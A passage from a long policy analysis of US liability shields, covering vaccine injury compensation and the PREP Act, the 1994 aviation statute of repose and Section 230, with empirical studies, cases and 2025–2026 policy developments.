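Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) report in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that vaccine prices fell after the program began, and they found no evidence that vaccines became less safe. They argue that liability does less good where the FDA already checks a product before sale, because it then works mainly as a tax that makes the product harder to afford. The fall in prices fits Manning's estimate, because a product whose price is mostly liability costs should become cheaper when the liability goes away.

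The Act was less successful at attracting new manufacturers. Only one company sold the MMR vaccine in the United States until 2022, and only two do now. Shortages also returned. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of trial lawyers, counted eight vaccine shortages in the early 2000s and blamed government price controls and a new wave of lawsuits. The plaintiffs sued over thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and argued that the Act protected vaccines but not additives. Plaintiffs in one class action sought $30 billion. Congress closed this possible gap in the Act's protection in 2002 but reopened it within months, after complaints that members had slipped the change into the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The shortages also had causes that a liability shield doesn't address, including production problems and one company's decision to stop making tetanus vaccine.

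Evidence on research is better because economists can compare diseases that a policy affected with diseases that it did not. An extra dollar of expected annual revenue from vaccines against a disease led to about six cents more in annual investment in researching and testing those vaccines. The estimate combines the 1986 Act with two policies that increased demand, Medicare's coverage of flu shots and a federal recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B, so it does not measure the effect of the shield alone. More vaccines went into clinical trials and eventually won approval, but there was no sign of an increase in basic research. Companies seem to have developed existing ideas rather than looked for new ones.

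The epidemiologist David Michaels (2007) was more skeptical, writing that vaccine development "slowed to a crawl in the 1990s" despite the shield. That claim is hard to reconcile with the FDA's licensing of the chickenpox and hepatitis A vaccines in 1995. The Act probably helped to keep manufacturers in the market and to encourage them to test more vaccines, but it did not make the market competitive.

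### Whether vaccines became safer

American children stopped receiving DTP, the old whooping cough vaccine, in the late 1990s. Its replacement, DTaP, uses a few purified pieces of the bacterium instead of the whole cell and causes fewer fevers and seizures. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) lists 3,986 petitions to the compensation program over DTP since 1988 and 619 over the basic DTaP vaccine. Those totals exaggerate the improvement because families faced a deadline to file for injuries from before the program began, and thousands did so in 1990 and 1991. Still, claims over DTaP are rare. From 2006 to 2024, manufacturers distributed about 384 million doses of DTaP and the childhood combinations containing it, and the program has compensated 281 of the petitions filed over them in that period, fewer than one per million doses.

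The Act did not prevent the switch to the purified vaccine, but it is hard to attribute the switch to the Act. Japan had introduced the purified vaccine in 1981, and the FDA did not license it for American infants until 1996. Lawsuits over DTP's design might have shortened the delay, but they might also have driven out the last manufacturer before it had a better vaccine to sell. The new vaccine's protection also turned out to fade sooner. A jury applying Sotomayor's test in the 1990s would have had to weigh fewer reactions against an unknown loss of protection, which is the difficulty Scalia described.

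Polio is a better example for the dissent. The killed vaccine that the Kansas jury preferred in 1984 became standard for American children in 2000. By then the oral vaccine had caused nearly all of the country's polio cases for two decades, about eight a year. The program has compensated 158 petitions over the oral vaccine and 11 over the killed one. Federal officials eventually chose the safer design, but the manufacturer had little legal reason to press them to do it sooner.

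The tax could have given companies such a reason. Congress originally set the rate by risk, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and six cents for a dose without the pertussis component. In 1997 it changed to the flat rate, which doesn't depend on how many injuries a vaccine causes. Vaccine makers now share the cost of one another's accidents, as the owners of nuclear plants do.

Other parts of the Act were meant to improve safety directly. It required health workers to report certain reactions, and in 1990 the government opened the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS, to collect the reports. A report does not prove that a vaccine caused the reaction, but a cluster of reports can reveal a problem. In 1999, reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction led the maker of a new rotavirus vaccine to withdraw it about a year after approval. VAERS thus helps expose hazards, as lawsuits do for other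 drugs, but it does not give anyone access to a company's internal documents.

Congress also told the health secretary to promote vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects, to set up a task force on how to do this, and to report every two years. The task force stopped work in 1998, and during a lawsuit in 2018 the health department acknowledged that it could not find any of the required reports. Yet in 2011 the Supreme Court had cited the government's duty to improve vaccines as one of the Act's substitutes for design lawsuits, so the dissent was right to worry about a vacuum on this point.

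The department revived the task force in August 2025. A year later, in the executive order *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), the White House asked the task force for plans to offer separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, develop alternatives to aluminum in vaccines, and improve safety monitoring. Separate shots could take up to ten years to become available, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (2026). They would also require more appointments and delay full protection, so this part of the order may reduce safety overall.

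### What the program has paid

By August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions. The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated almost exactly half. It had spent about $5.7 billion, including about $650 million on lawyers. HRSA notes that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury.

Congress wrote the Act with disabled children in mind, but most petitions now concern flu shots, which adults also receive, and many are for shoulder injuries from a badly placed needle. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports that petitioners won compensation in 77% of the cases decided from 2016 to 2025, up from 28% in the previous ten years. The rate rose partly because the health department added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017, and partly because the earlier figure includes thousands of failed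 autism claims.

Congress wanted a decision within 240 days, but the average case takes two to three years. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, or about 425 for each special master. New petitions rose 62% in a decade, but the law still allows only eight special masters. The delays are not caused by a lack of money for awards, since the trust fund held $4.66 billion that September and was earning more from interest than from the tax. Congress has also never raised the $250,000 limits. Prices have roughly tripled since 1986, so the limits would need to be about $750,000 to be worth the same today.

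### The emergency shield of 2005

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress worried that companies would refuse to make vaccines and drugs for an emergency if they could be sued. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, lets the health secretary issue a declaration that protects those who make, distribute or administer such products from most lawsuits. Injured people can sue only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so even gross negligence is not enough.

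They can apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which differs from the 1986 program in almost every respect that matters to them.

| | 1986 program | 2005 program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Special masters in a court | Health department staff |
| Time to file an injury claim | Three years from the first symptom | One year from the treatment |
| Proof of cause | More likely than not, with many injuries presumed | "Compelling, reliable, valid" evidence, with few injuries presumed |
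| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Source of money | Tax on vaccines | Yearly decisions by Congress |

In a 2005 statement that Grey quotes, three Democratic senators objected to this imbalance, saying that drug companies were getting a gift while the public got "a bag of coal".

The fund was small and little used until the pandemic. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, counted 491 claims in the fund's first decade and 13,333 after Covid-19 arrived. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,152 claims over Covid-19 vaccines and treatments filed by June 2026. Of these, 6,745 were still pending and 7,407 had been decided. The program had found 109 claims eligible and paid 60.

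Most of the rejected claims failed for reasons other than the medical evidence. The program turned down 2,944 because it did not receive the records it had requested, 2,633 because they were filed late, and 264 because they did not involve a covered product. Of the remaining 1,566 claims, about 7% succeeded. Covid-19 claims may be weaker on average than claims over flu shots, but many good claims would also fail because of the one-year deadline and the lack of help with a lawyer. KFF found that about three-quarters of the payments made since 2010 were for less than $10,000, although one was for $5.9 million.

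Companies produced Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. But the federal government also paid for much of the development and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so we can't tell from the pandemic how much the shield contributed. Manufacturers might well have insisted on some protection before supplying a new product to almost everyone. The government could have given them that protection without making the compensation fund so weak, because a one-year deadline for claims and a lack of payment for lawyers do little to persuade a company to make a vaccine.

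### Attempts to change or end the protections

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary in 2025. That year he called the 1986 compensation program a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption". The program does have delays, but he gave no evidence of corruption.

Kennedy also argues that the injury table is too narrow and should include autism. People close to him have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions, and a group of petitioners' lawyers has threatened to sue unless the department adds more injuries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026), the lawyers read the Act as requiring the table to list any injury "associated with" a vaccine in published studies. But an association can be a coincidence, and there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism.

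Adding autism could also bankrupt the fund. At $500,000 each, about 9,300 awards would use up its $4.66 billion. Roughly one American child in 31 has an autism diagnosis, which comes to more than 100,000 children in each year's births. Awards to a tenth of the families from a single year would empty the fund.

A table for Covid-19 injuries is easier to defend. Doctors recognize that some of the vaccines can, in rare cases, cause heart inflammation, and a table would spare each patient from having to prove this. AMGA's *Immunizations Brief* (2026) notes that the idea first appeared on the federal agenda in 2023, under President Biden. Kennedy's department took it up in July 2026 and planned to publish a proposal in November. In October it also opened a clinic to study people who report health problems after vaccination, and proposed paying doctors to file VAERS reports, according to The Jerusalem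 Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. More reporting could reveal real hazards, but paying for reports could also raise the count without any change in safety, which would make the figures harder to interpret.

The health secretary may be able to weaken the shield without Congress by removing vaccines from the table, because the 1986 Act protects only the vaccines listed there. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether the secretary has this power. In January 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, including the flu shot. A federal court in Massachusetts suspended the new recommendations in March, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics, and the government appealed in April. If the secretary also removed flu vaccine from the table, injured people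 would lose access to the fund and could sue the manufacturer directly. The manufacturer might still have to pay the tax, since only Congress can repeal it.

In July 2026, Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill to update the 1986 program and let people with pending Covid-19 vaccine claims use it (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation*, 2026). An earlier version, which never came to a vote, would also have added special masters and raised the limits on awards. A 2025 bill from Representative Paul Gosar, a Republican, would instead remove the 1986 protections and let injured people sue manufacturers directly.

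Supporters of repeal argue that a safe product should not need immunity, and that companies will test their vaccines more carefully if they can be sued over them. *Repeal the 1986 Vaccine Injury Law*, a 2026 petition by the Vaccine Safety Research Foundation, makes both arguments. The first does not fit the history of DTP, where uncertain science and large claims drove manufacturers out of the market even though the vaccine prevented many more injuries than it caused. The second is stronger, because the government did little to fulfill its duty to promote safer designs. Congress could address this by enforcing the duty or by charging a higher tax on vaccines that cause more injuries.

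Repealing the 1986 law would help a family with strong evidence of serious harm, whose award for pain and suffering would no longer be capped at $250,000. It would help today's typical petitioner much less. Someone with a sore shoulder from a badly placed needle would have to find a lawyer willing to sue the pharmacist, and then prove that the pharmacist was careless.

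## Small aircraft: the 1994 limit on lawsuits over old planes

Aircraft makers won much less protection than vaccine makers. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 stops people from suing the maker of a small plane over an accident once the plane is more than 18 years old. It does not cap damages, and ordinary liability rules still apply to newer planes. The Act is the narrowest of the seven shields. It also produced unusually good evidence on safety, because economists could compare planes on either side of the age limit.

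General aviation means all civil flying outside the airlines, from flying lessons and crop dusting to corporate jets. About 70% of the aircraft are single-engine propeller planes, and most of the argument was about these.

### Why sales collapsed

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). The industry's yearly spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

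Planes last for decades, and before the 1994 limit people could sue the manufacturer over any that still flew. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that Cessna spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits while it was making no piston planes. One suit concerned a plane that was 47 years old. Beech, the third large maker, reviewed 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had blamed none of them on a design or manufacturing defect. The claims still cost Beech an average of $530,000 each.

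The manufacturers said that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the cost of every new plane. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, explain why that figure is misleading. Suppose a company has 100,000 planes in service, builds 200 more in a year, and pays $20 million for insurance. The premium comes to $100,000 per new plane, but only about $200 when divided among all the planes that could crash. The cost per new plane rises when sales fall, even if the company faces no more lawsuits than before.

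The timing of the collapse also fits poorly with lawsuits as the cause. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), a collection of participants' memories, puts shipments at about 2,500 by the mid-1980s, so about nine-tenths of the decline had already happened by then. Yet liability insurance was cheap and easy to get until the early 1980s, according to Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022). Fuel prices jumped in 1979, interest rates reached 19% in 1981, and a recession followed. Spending on private boats fell by 66% from 1979 to 1982. Manufacturers had also built too many planes in the late 1970s, partly because veterans rushed to take flying lessons before a federal subsidy ran out, so buyers could then choose from thousands of cheap used planes.

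Liability explains why sales didn't recover better than it explains why they collapsed. Sales had also halved between 1966 and 1970, but they recovered that time. After the later collapse, they stayed low even as the economy grew in the later 1980s. Liability was only one cause of this, since buyers could still choose used planes and Congress had repealed a tax credit that made new ones affordable for businesses.

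### How Congress arrived at 18 years

Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, where the industry was centered, introduced a broad liability bill in 1986, but it failed in three successive Congresses. The manufacturers then reduced their demands to a statute of repose, a deadline for suing that runs from the sale of the product. They argued that if a plane had a serious defect, someone would discover it within that time. Ed Bolen, then Kassebaum's aide, told AIN that the sponsors had already raised the limit from 12 years to 15 when Senator Howard Metzenbaum, a fierce opponent, asked for 18. When they objected that this was a long time, Metzenbaum replied that he was coming down from no limit at all.

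The Senate passed the bill by 91 to 8. ProPublica lists 305 cosponsors in the House, including 135 Democrats. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee blocked it until Representative Dan Glickman, whose district included Wichita, had 216 of the 218 signatures needed to force it out of the committee. The machinists' union lobbied for the bill because its members wanted the factory jobs. Clinton called it a "job-creating and job-restoring measure" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994).

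Many of the people who would lose the right to sue also supported the bill. John Yodice, a lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, told Congress in 1997 that the group had taken "a leading role" in supporting it. Pilots wanted cheaper planes and newer technology, and the association reported that 92% of them favored the bill. Their passengers would also lose the right to sue, but no such group represented them.

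Supporters could also point to a strong regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It approves each design and the process for building it, requires yearly inspections, and can ground every plane of a given model. By Shavell's reasoning, a shield should do less harm to safety in such an industry than in one with little regulation.

### What the Act bars and what it allows

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying a scheduled passenger service. Its 18-year limit on lawsuits starts when the manufacturer delivers the plane to its first buyer or to a dealer. If someone later replaces or adds a part, a new 18-year period begins for that part alone. Suppose a plane delivered in 1970 gets a new fuel pump in 1990 and crashes in 2000. The victims can sue the pump's maker if the pump caused the crash, but they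 cannot sue the plane's maker over the design of the wing.

Congress wrote four exceptions into the Act:

- A victim can sue if the manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld safety information it had to report, and this is connected to the harm.
- Patients can sue if they were aboard for emergency treatment.
- People who were not aboard, such as someone in a house that the plane hits, can sue.
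- A buyer can enforce a written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years.

The exceptions for patients and people on the ground were political concessions for victims who, unlike pilots, had not agreed to give up their rights. The Act overrides any state law that allows more time to sue, but a state can set a shorter deadline.

Victims can also still sue a careless pilot or mechanic. Rodriguez reports that manufacturers' insurance premiums stabilized after 1994, while premiums for some repair shops and flight schools tripled as lawyers looked for other defendants. Some of the cost of lawsuits therefore moved to businesses that maintain old planes. That may be appropriate, since these businesses have more control over an old plane's condition than its maker does.

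### Whether the Act revived the industry

Cessna's chairman, Russ Meyer, left the signing ceremony and announced that the company would make piston planes again. Cessna opened a factory in Independence, Kansas, in 1996. Industry shipments rose from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000, and piston shipments nearly quadrupled. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80.

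GAO asked six experts what had caused the recovery in manufacturing, and they rated the Act as the most important factor. Three of the six worked for associations of manufacturers, pilots or state aviation officials, so the panel was not neutral. The experts also credited the strong economy and fractional ownership, in which several buyers share an aircraft, and they thought fractional ownership had done the most for the growth of general aviation as a whole. But its customers mostly bought shares in business jets, so it can't explain much of the rise in piston planes. Cessna's return, which the company had promised if Congress acted, explains more of that rise.

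The recovery was also small compared with the decline. Shipments in 2000 were 16% of the 1978 level, and the industry has never regained its 1970s output. The number of private pilots fell another 13% between 1994 and 1998.

The average price of a new piston plane rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, although the Act's supporters had expected prices to fall. Manufacturers said this was because they were selling more advanced models. A rough calculation suggests that the Act could not have cut prices much anyway. The industry spent $210 million on liability in 1986, or about $1,050 for each of the roughly 200,000 planes in service. If a new plane costs its maker that much every year for 28 years, the Act removes the last ten years of the cost, or $10,500. Because those savings start 18 years after the sale, they are worth only about $2,200 on the day of sale at a 7% discount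 rate. That is about 2% of the average price of a single-engine piston plane in 1990, which was $112,000.

Most of the relief was therefore for planes the companies had already sold. Cessna had to pay for lawsuits over those planes whether or not it built new ones. Removing that burden probably helped mainly by improving the companies' finances and making the businesses easier to value. Bolen recalls that nobody had wanted to buy Piper out of bankruptcy because potential buyers could not tell how much lawsuits over its old planes might cost them.

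The Act may also have encouraged new technology. Unison Industries, which makes engine ignition systems, developed an electronic system before 1985 but kept it off the market because it feared that lawyers would use the better product as evidence that its older ones were defective. Unison began selling electronic systems after 1994 and told Congress that it would not have made the investment without the Act. But Unison was defending a law it liked, and NASA and the FAA started their own program in 1994 to modernize small planes.

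### What owners did when they could no longer sue

A shield can change the behavior of customers as well as manufacturers. Suppose a crash would cost $1 million and the manufacturer would pay 60% of it, leaving the owner to bear $400,000. An inspection that cuts the chance of a crash by one in a thousand is then worth $400 to the owner. Once the owner cannot sue, the same inspection is worth $1,000. An owner who refused to pay $700 for it before should now agree to, which is moral hazard in reverse.

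A change in liability usually affects manufacturers and customers at once, so accident figures cannot separate their responses. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2008) uses the age limit to solve this problem. An owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer when a plane turns 18, but the manufacturer designs a whole model at once and cannot redesign a plane when it reaches that age. If accidents suddenly fall at 18 years, owners and pilots are the likely reason. They have a lot of control over the risk, since pilot error played a part in 80% of fatal general aviation accidents from 1994 to 1998.

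Helland and Tabarrok linked federal accident records to the FAA's register of aircraft for 1982 to 2003. They drew a sample of 20,000 from more than 210,000 planes. Half of the sampled planes had been in an accident, so the calculations gave those planes less weight to match their share of the fleet. Helland and Tabarrok also controlled for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture, type of owner and approved uses.

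| Comparison | Change in the chance of an accident |
| --- | --- |
| Planes over 18 and younger planes, before and after 1994 | −11.2% |
| Planes before and after turning 18, in 1995–2003 | −11.6% |
| Planes aged 19 and planes aged 17, before and after 1994 | About −15%, but not statistically significant |

As a check, they tested 1987 as a false date for the Act's passage and found no effect. The revised version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), raised the main estimate to 13.6%, as Tabarrok explained in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

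Owners seem to have flown less often and with more care. The 2008 version used an FAA survey to estimate that the Act reduced the share of planes in active use by about 5%, as owners retired old planes sooner. It also estimated that the Act reduced night flying, which is more dangerous, by about 67%. Night hours were already a small part of the total, and the survey data covered only two years after the Act.

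There was no survey of flight plans, seat belt use or inspections, so Helland and Tabarrok looked for them in accident reports. Planes that crash are a biased sample, because careful owners have fewer crashes. To reduce the bias, they examined accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, because these could happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, pilots of planes that had passed the age limit became more likely to have filed a flight plan and to be wearing a seat belt, and recent inspections rose by 14.5%.

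The evidence that owners responded is good, but it does not show that the Act saved lives. The study measures accidents per plane per year, so the rate falls when owners fly less, even if each flight is no safer. Some of the drop came from owners giving up flights they would have enjoyed. The 2008 version also estimated that the Act would prevent 58 deaths a year, but this assumed that fatal accidents fell as much as others, even though pilots already have a strong reason to avoid a fatal crash, whoever pays afterwards. When that version separated accidents by severity, only minor ones had clearly fallen. The published version also found a decline in major accidents, but only in those without a mechanical failure.

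### Whether lawsuits had made flying more dangerous

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, describe another way liability can affect safety through customers. When new planes become expensive, pilots keep flying old ones or build their own from kits. Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Homebuilt planes also have more accidents and deaths than factory-built ones.

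An older fleet plausibly has more accidents, but Nelson and Drews blame liability for a 90% fall in sales. If recession, fuel prices and the glut of used planes caused much of that fall, they also caused much of the fleet's aging. The accident rate fell from about 10 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about 7 in 1998, so Nelson and Drews are claiming that it would have fallen faster with a newer fleet.

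By the same logic, the Act should improve safety only slowly, as new planes replace old ones. Even if every plane shipped in 2000 had replaced an old one, just 1.3% of the fleet would have been new.

### What manufacturers might do differently

Helland and Tabarrok's study cannot show whether the Act made manufacturers less careful, because they had designed and sold these planes long before it passed. The study also cannot show whether the Act made planes designed since 1994 safer or more dangerous. The effect on new designs is probably small, since a manufacturer can still be sued over each plane for 18 years after selling it.

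The greater risk is that a manufacturer will neglect a known defect in its old planes. Beech introduced the Bonanza, a popular plane with an unusual V-shaped tail, in 1947. Tarry and Truitt report that about 250 of them broke apart in the air, killing more than 500 people. Some owners had engineers design a repair in 1957, but Beech declined to change the structure. The next year, Beech calculated in an internal study that a conventional tail would cost about $1,000 more per plane. Beech acted only after 1985, when it lost a lawsuit over the death of Joseph Beyer, whose Bonanza had broken up in 1979.

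Beyer's plane was 23 years old, so under the 1994 Act his family would have needed an exception to sue. Rodriguez thinks they could have shown that Beech had misled regulators. That might have been difficult, because federal investigators had been warning about the tail since 1956. The case is not a clear success for lawsuits either. Beech won every earlier suit over the tail, so the threat of liability took nearly thirty years to produce a repair.

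### How courts and Congress have treated the exceptions

Courts have been fairly generous to victims who allege concealment. In *Butler v. Bell Helicopter*, a helicopter built in 1976 crashed in 1998 when part of its tail rotor failed, killing four people. Bell had asked the FAA to approve longer intervals between maintenance without mentioning at least five military crashes that involved the same part. A California appeals court let the case continue. The warranty exception has helped victims much less. Judges have dismissed several claims because the victims could not prove a written warranty existed.

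The law review article *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008) accepts that the Act helped the industry but argues that its ambiguous wording has frustrated victims, and asks Congress to amend it. Congress has not done so. A government compilation of the Act's text from February 2020 still carried the note "This Act has not been amended". By 2005, other industries had asked for a similar federal deadline on lawsuits, but Congress had not granted them one.

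## Online platforms: Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites, apps and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress debated the aircraft shield for eight years but passed Section 230 quickly, as a short addition to a much larger bill. Most of the law's breadth comes from a court ruling a year later. The law has no expiry date and no compensation fund. No federal agency approves a social network's design before launch, as the FAA does for a plane, so little replaces the lawsuits that Section 230 blocks.

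### A ruling that penalized moderation

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board about investing. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. (The firm's founder and its president both pleaded guilty to fraud in 1999.)

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) turned on an old distinction in defamation law between publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a damaging falsehood it prints, even if someone else wrote it. A distributor, such as a bookstore, is liable only if it knew or should have known about the falsehood. In 1991 a federal court had treated Prodigy's rival CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review the material. Prodigy wanted to be a family-friendly service, so it screened messages for offensive words and removed some of the messages. A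 New York trial court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating.

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 in response. It contains two protections:

- Courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
- A service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

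Neither protection applies to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. The Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's main limits on indecent material in 1997, but Section 230 remained in force.

Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told a Senate committee that on one view the second protection would have been enough (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). One weakness in this argument is that Stratton Oakmont sued over a message Prodigy had left up, not one it had removed. But Congress could have addressed that by specifying that a service does not become the publisher of all its messages by moderating some of them. By Grey's test, the case for anything broader was weak, because the claims history consisted mainly of one trial court's ruling, in a dispute that ended with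 an apology from Prodigy.

### How *Zeran* widened the shield

Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisement told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but soon received death threats and an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the advertisement after he complained, but new ones kept appearing. He sued AOL for responding too slowly.

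In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher but did not mention distributors, which had always been liable for material they knew about. A federal appeals court held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the immunity covered AOL even after Zeran had warned it about the material.

The judges worried that if every complaint created a legal risk, services might "severely restrict the number and type of messages posted" (quoted in *26 Words*, an undergraduate thesis on Section 230 cases; Zaher, 2021). Legal costs support their prediction. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, says a motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, even when Section 230 is the only defense. If a post earns a website ten cents in advertising and a case costs $15,000, the site is better off deleting the post when the chance of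 a lawsuit is more than 1 in 150,000, whether or not the complaint is true.

The ruling went to the opposite extreme by freeing services from liability even when they ignore a complaint that is plainly true. Carson considers the decision reasonable given how little guidance Congress had provided, but blames it for much of what followed. Other appeals courts adopted the same broad reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that reading is correct, although Justice Clarence Thomas questioned it in 2020. In 2023, the Court decided a case about YouTube's recommendations without interpreting Section 230.

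### How often the defense succeeds

*Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (Ardia 2010) examined the 184 Section 230 decisions that courts had issued by September 2009. Courts found that Section 230 blocked at least one claim in 59.8% of the decisions, and more than a third of the claims survived the defense. Plaintiffs still had to prove the claims that survived. Courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defense, so even successful defendants had legal bills.

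About half of the decisions involved defamation or similar claims. Section 230 leaves the person who wrote a defamatory post liable, and supporters say suing that person is the proper remedy. But the writer was anonymous in about 41% of the decisions, and a victim who can't identify the writer may have nobody to sue.

In Zaher's later sample of federal decisions from 2010 to 2020, courts granted immunity in 111 of 140, or 79.3%, a higher rate than Ardia's. Zaher, who had worked at a large technology company, had first excluded 41 decisions because they dealt with Section 230 only in passing or involved the wrong kind of defendant. If all 41 had counted as failures of the defense, the rate would have been 61%, almost the same as Ardia's. Differences in how the two studies chose their cases could therefore explain much of the apparent rise.

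The Internet Association, a trade group for large platforms, published its own review of more than 500 cases in 2020. Goldman (2020), in *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases*, reports the review's finding that 43% of the decisions mainly concerned defamation. Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, argues that removing the immunity only makes a case more expensive if the defendant would win under other law anyway. That is a good argument for a quick procedure to dismiss weak claims, but it does not justify blocking strong ones.

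All three counts omit people who never sued because a lawyer told them Section 230 would defeat their claim. The law's largest effect may be on these unfiled claims.

### What the shield is worth

The Internet Association paid for the best-known estimate of Section 230's economic value, by Christian Dippon of NERA Economic Consulting. Dippon calculated in 2017 that weaker legal protections for online services would eliminate 425,000 U.S. jobs and reduce output by $44 billion a year, about 0.2% of the economy. The estimate combines Section 230 with a separate copyright law, so it does not isolate the value of Section 230.

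Others have cited the market value of internet companies as evidence of Section 230's benefits. In 2015, the law professor David Post credited Cox and Wyden with helping to create about a trillion dollars of value. But only about 7% of Americans had internet access in 1996, according to Carson, and the industry would have grown enormously under almost any liability rule.

Copyright law is a useful comparison because it applies to the same companies. In 1998 Congress protected online services from copyright claims over their users' uploads if they remove infringing material when the copyright owner notifies them. This is close to the rule that Zeran wanted for defamation. Under this rule, YouTube became the largest video site in the world, despite a billion-dollar lawsuit from the media company Viacom. Platforms also grew in the European Union, where a service can lose its protection if it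 knows about illegal material and does not act.

These examples suggest that large platforms could have grown with a narrower shield. They are weaker evidence that small sites could have, because small sites cannot afford many motions at the costs Engine cites or a staff to judge every complaint. The copyright system also leads services to remove some lawful material. Section 230 probably increased the variety of websites, and of what people could say on them, more than it increased the total size of the industry.

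### Moderation and the reason to redesign

Supporters credit Section 230 with making the internet safer. In *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) argues that the law removed the legal incentives against moderation, so platforms could take down harmful material without becoming liable for the material they left up. This is right about the *Stratton Oakmont* problem, since a platform that removes a million threats and misses one does not face greater liability because it moderated.

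But a site that removes nothing gets the same immunity for its users' posts as one that employs thousands of moderators. Platforms moderate mainly because advertisers and users dislike unpleasant sites. That pressure is weak when the harm falls on people other than advertisers and users, or when the harmful feature also keeps people watching.

In 2016 and 2017, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. Herrick complained to Grindr dozens of times, then sued, arguing that the app was defective because it lacked safety features that could have stopped the impersonation. A federal court dismissed those claims as barred by Section 230, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. Grindr was in the same position as the immune firm in the earlier worked example, which has no financial reason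 to buy even a cheap safety measure.

Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and several families blamed it for car crashes. Snap, the app's maker, kept the filter through years of criticism and lawsuits. In May 2021 an appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect the company, and Snap removed the filter the next month. Snap said that few people still used it, so the ruling may not have been the only reason, but the timing suggests that liability influenced the decision.

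Section 230 probably increased the removal of bad posts while reducing the pressure to fix dangerous features. It is hard to measure which effect was larger because the law covers the whole country and platforms changed so much after 1996. A law could encourage removal and still keep the pressure to fix features if it protected decisions about individual posts but not product design. Courts have been moving toward that position.

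### The exceptions Congress added

The first major carve-out concerned sex trafficking. Backpage, a classified advertising site, was the largest online market for commercial sex. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 blocked a suit against Backpage by girls whom traffickers had advertised on the site. Congress responded in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. FOSTA opened platforms to some state prosecutions and to civil suits under the federal trafficking law. It also created a new federal crime of running a platform with the intent to promote prostitution, and allowed some victims of that crime to claim damages.

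GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that the Justice Department had brought only one case under FOSTA's new criminal provision in almost three years. No court had ordered restitution or awarded damages under that provision, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit seeking damages. Officials told GAO that they had rarely used the provision because it was new and older criminal statutes worked well. Section 230 had never protected anyone from federal criminal law, and federal authorities had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA took effect.

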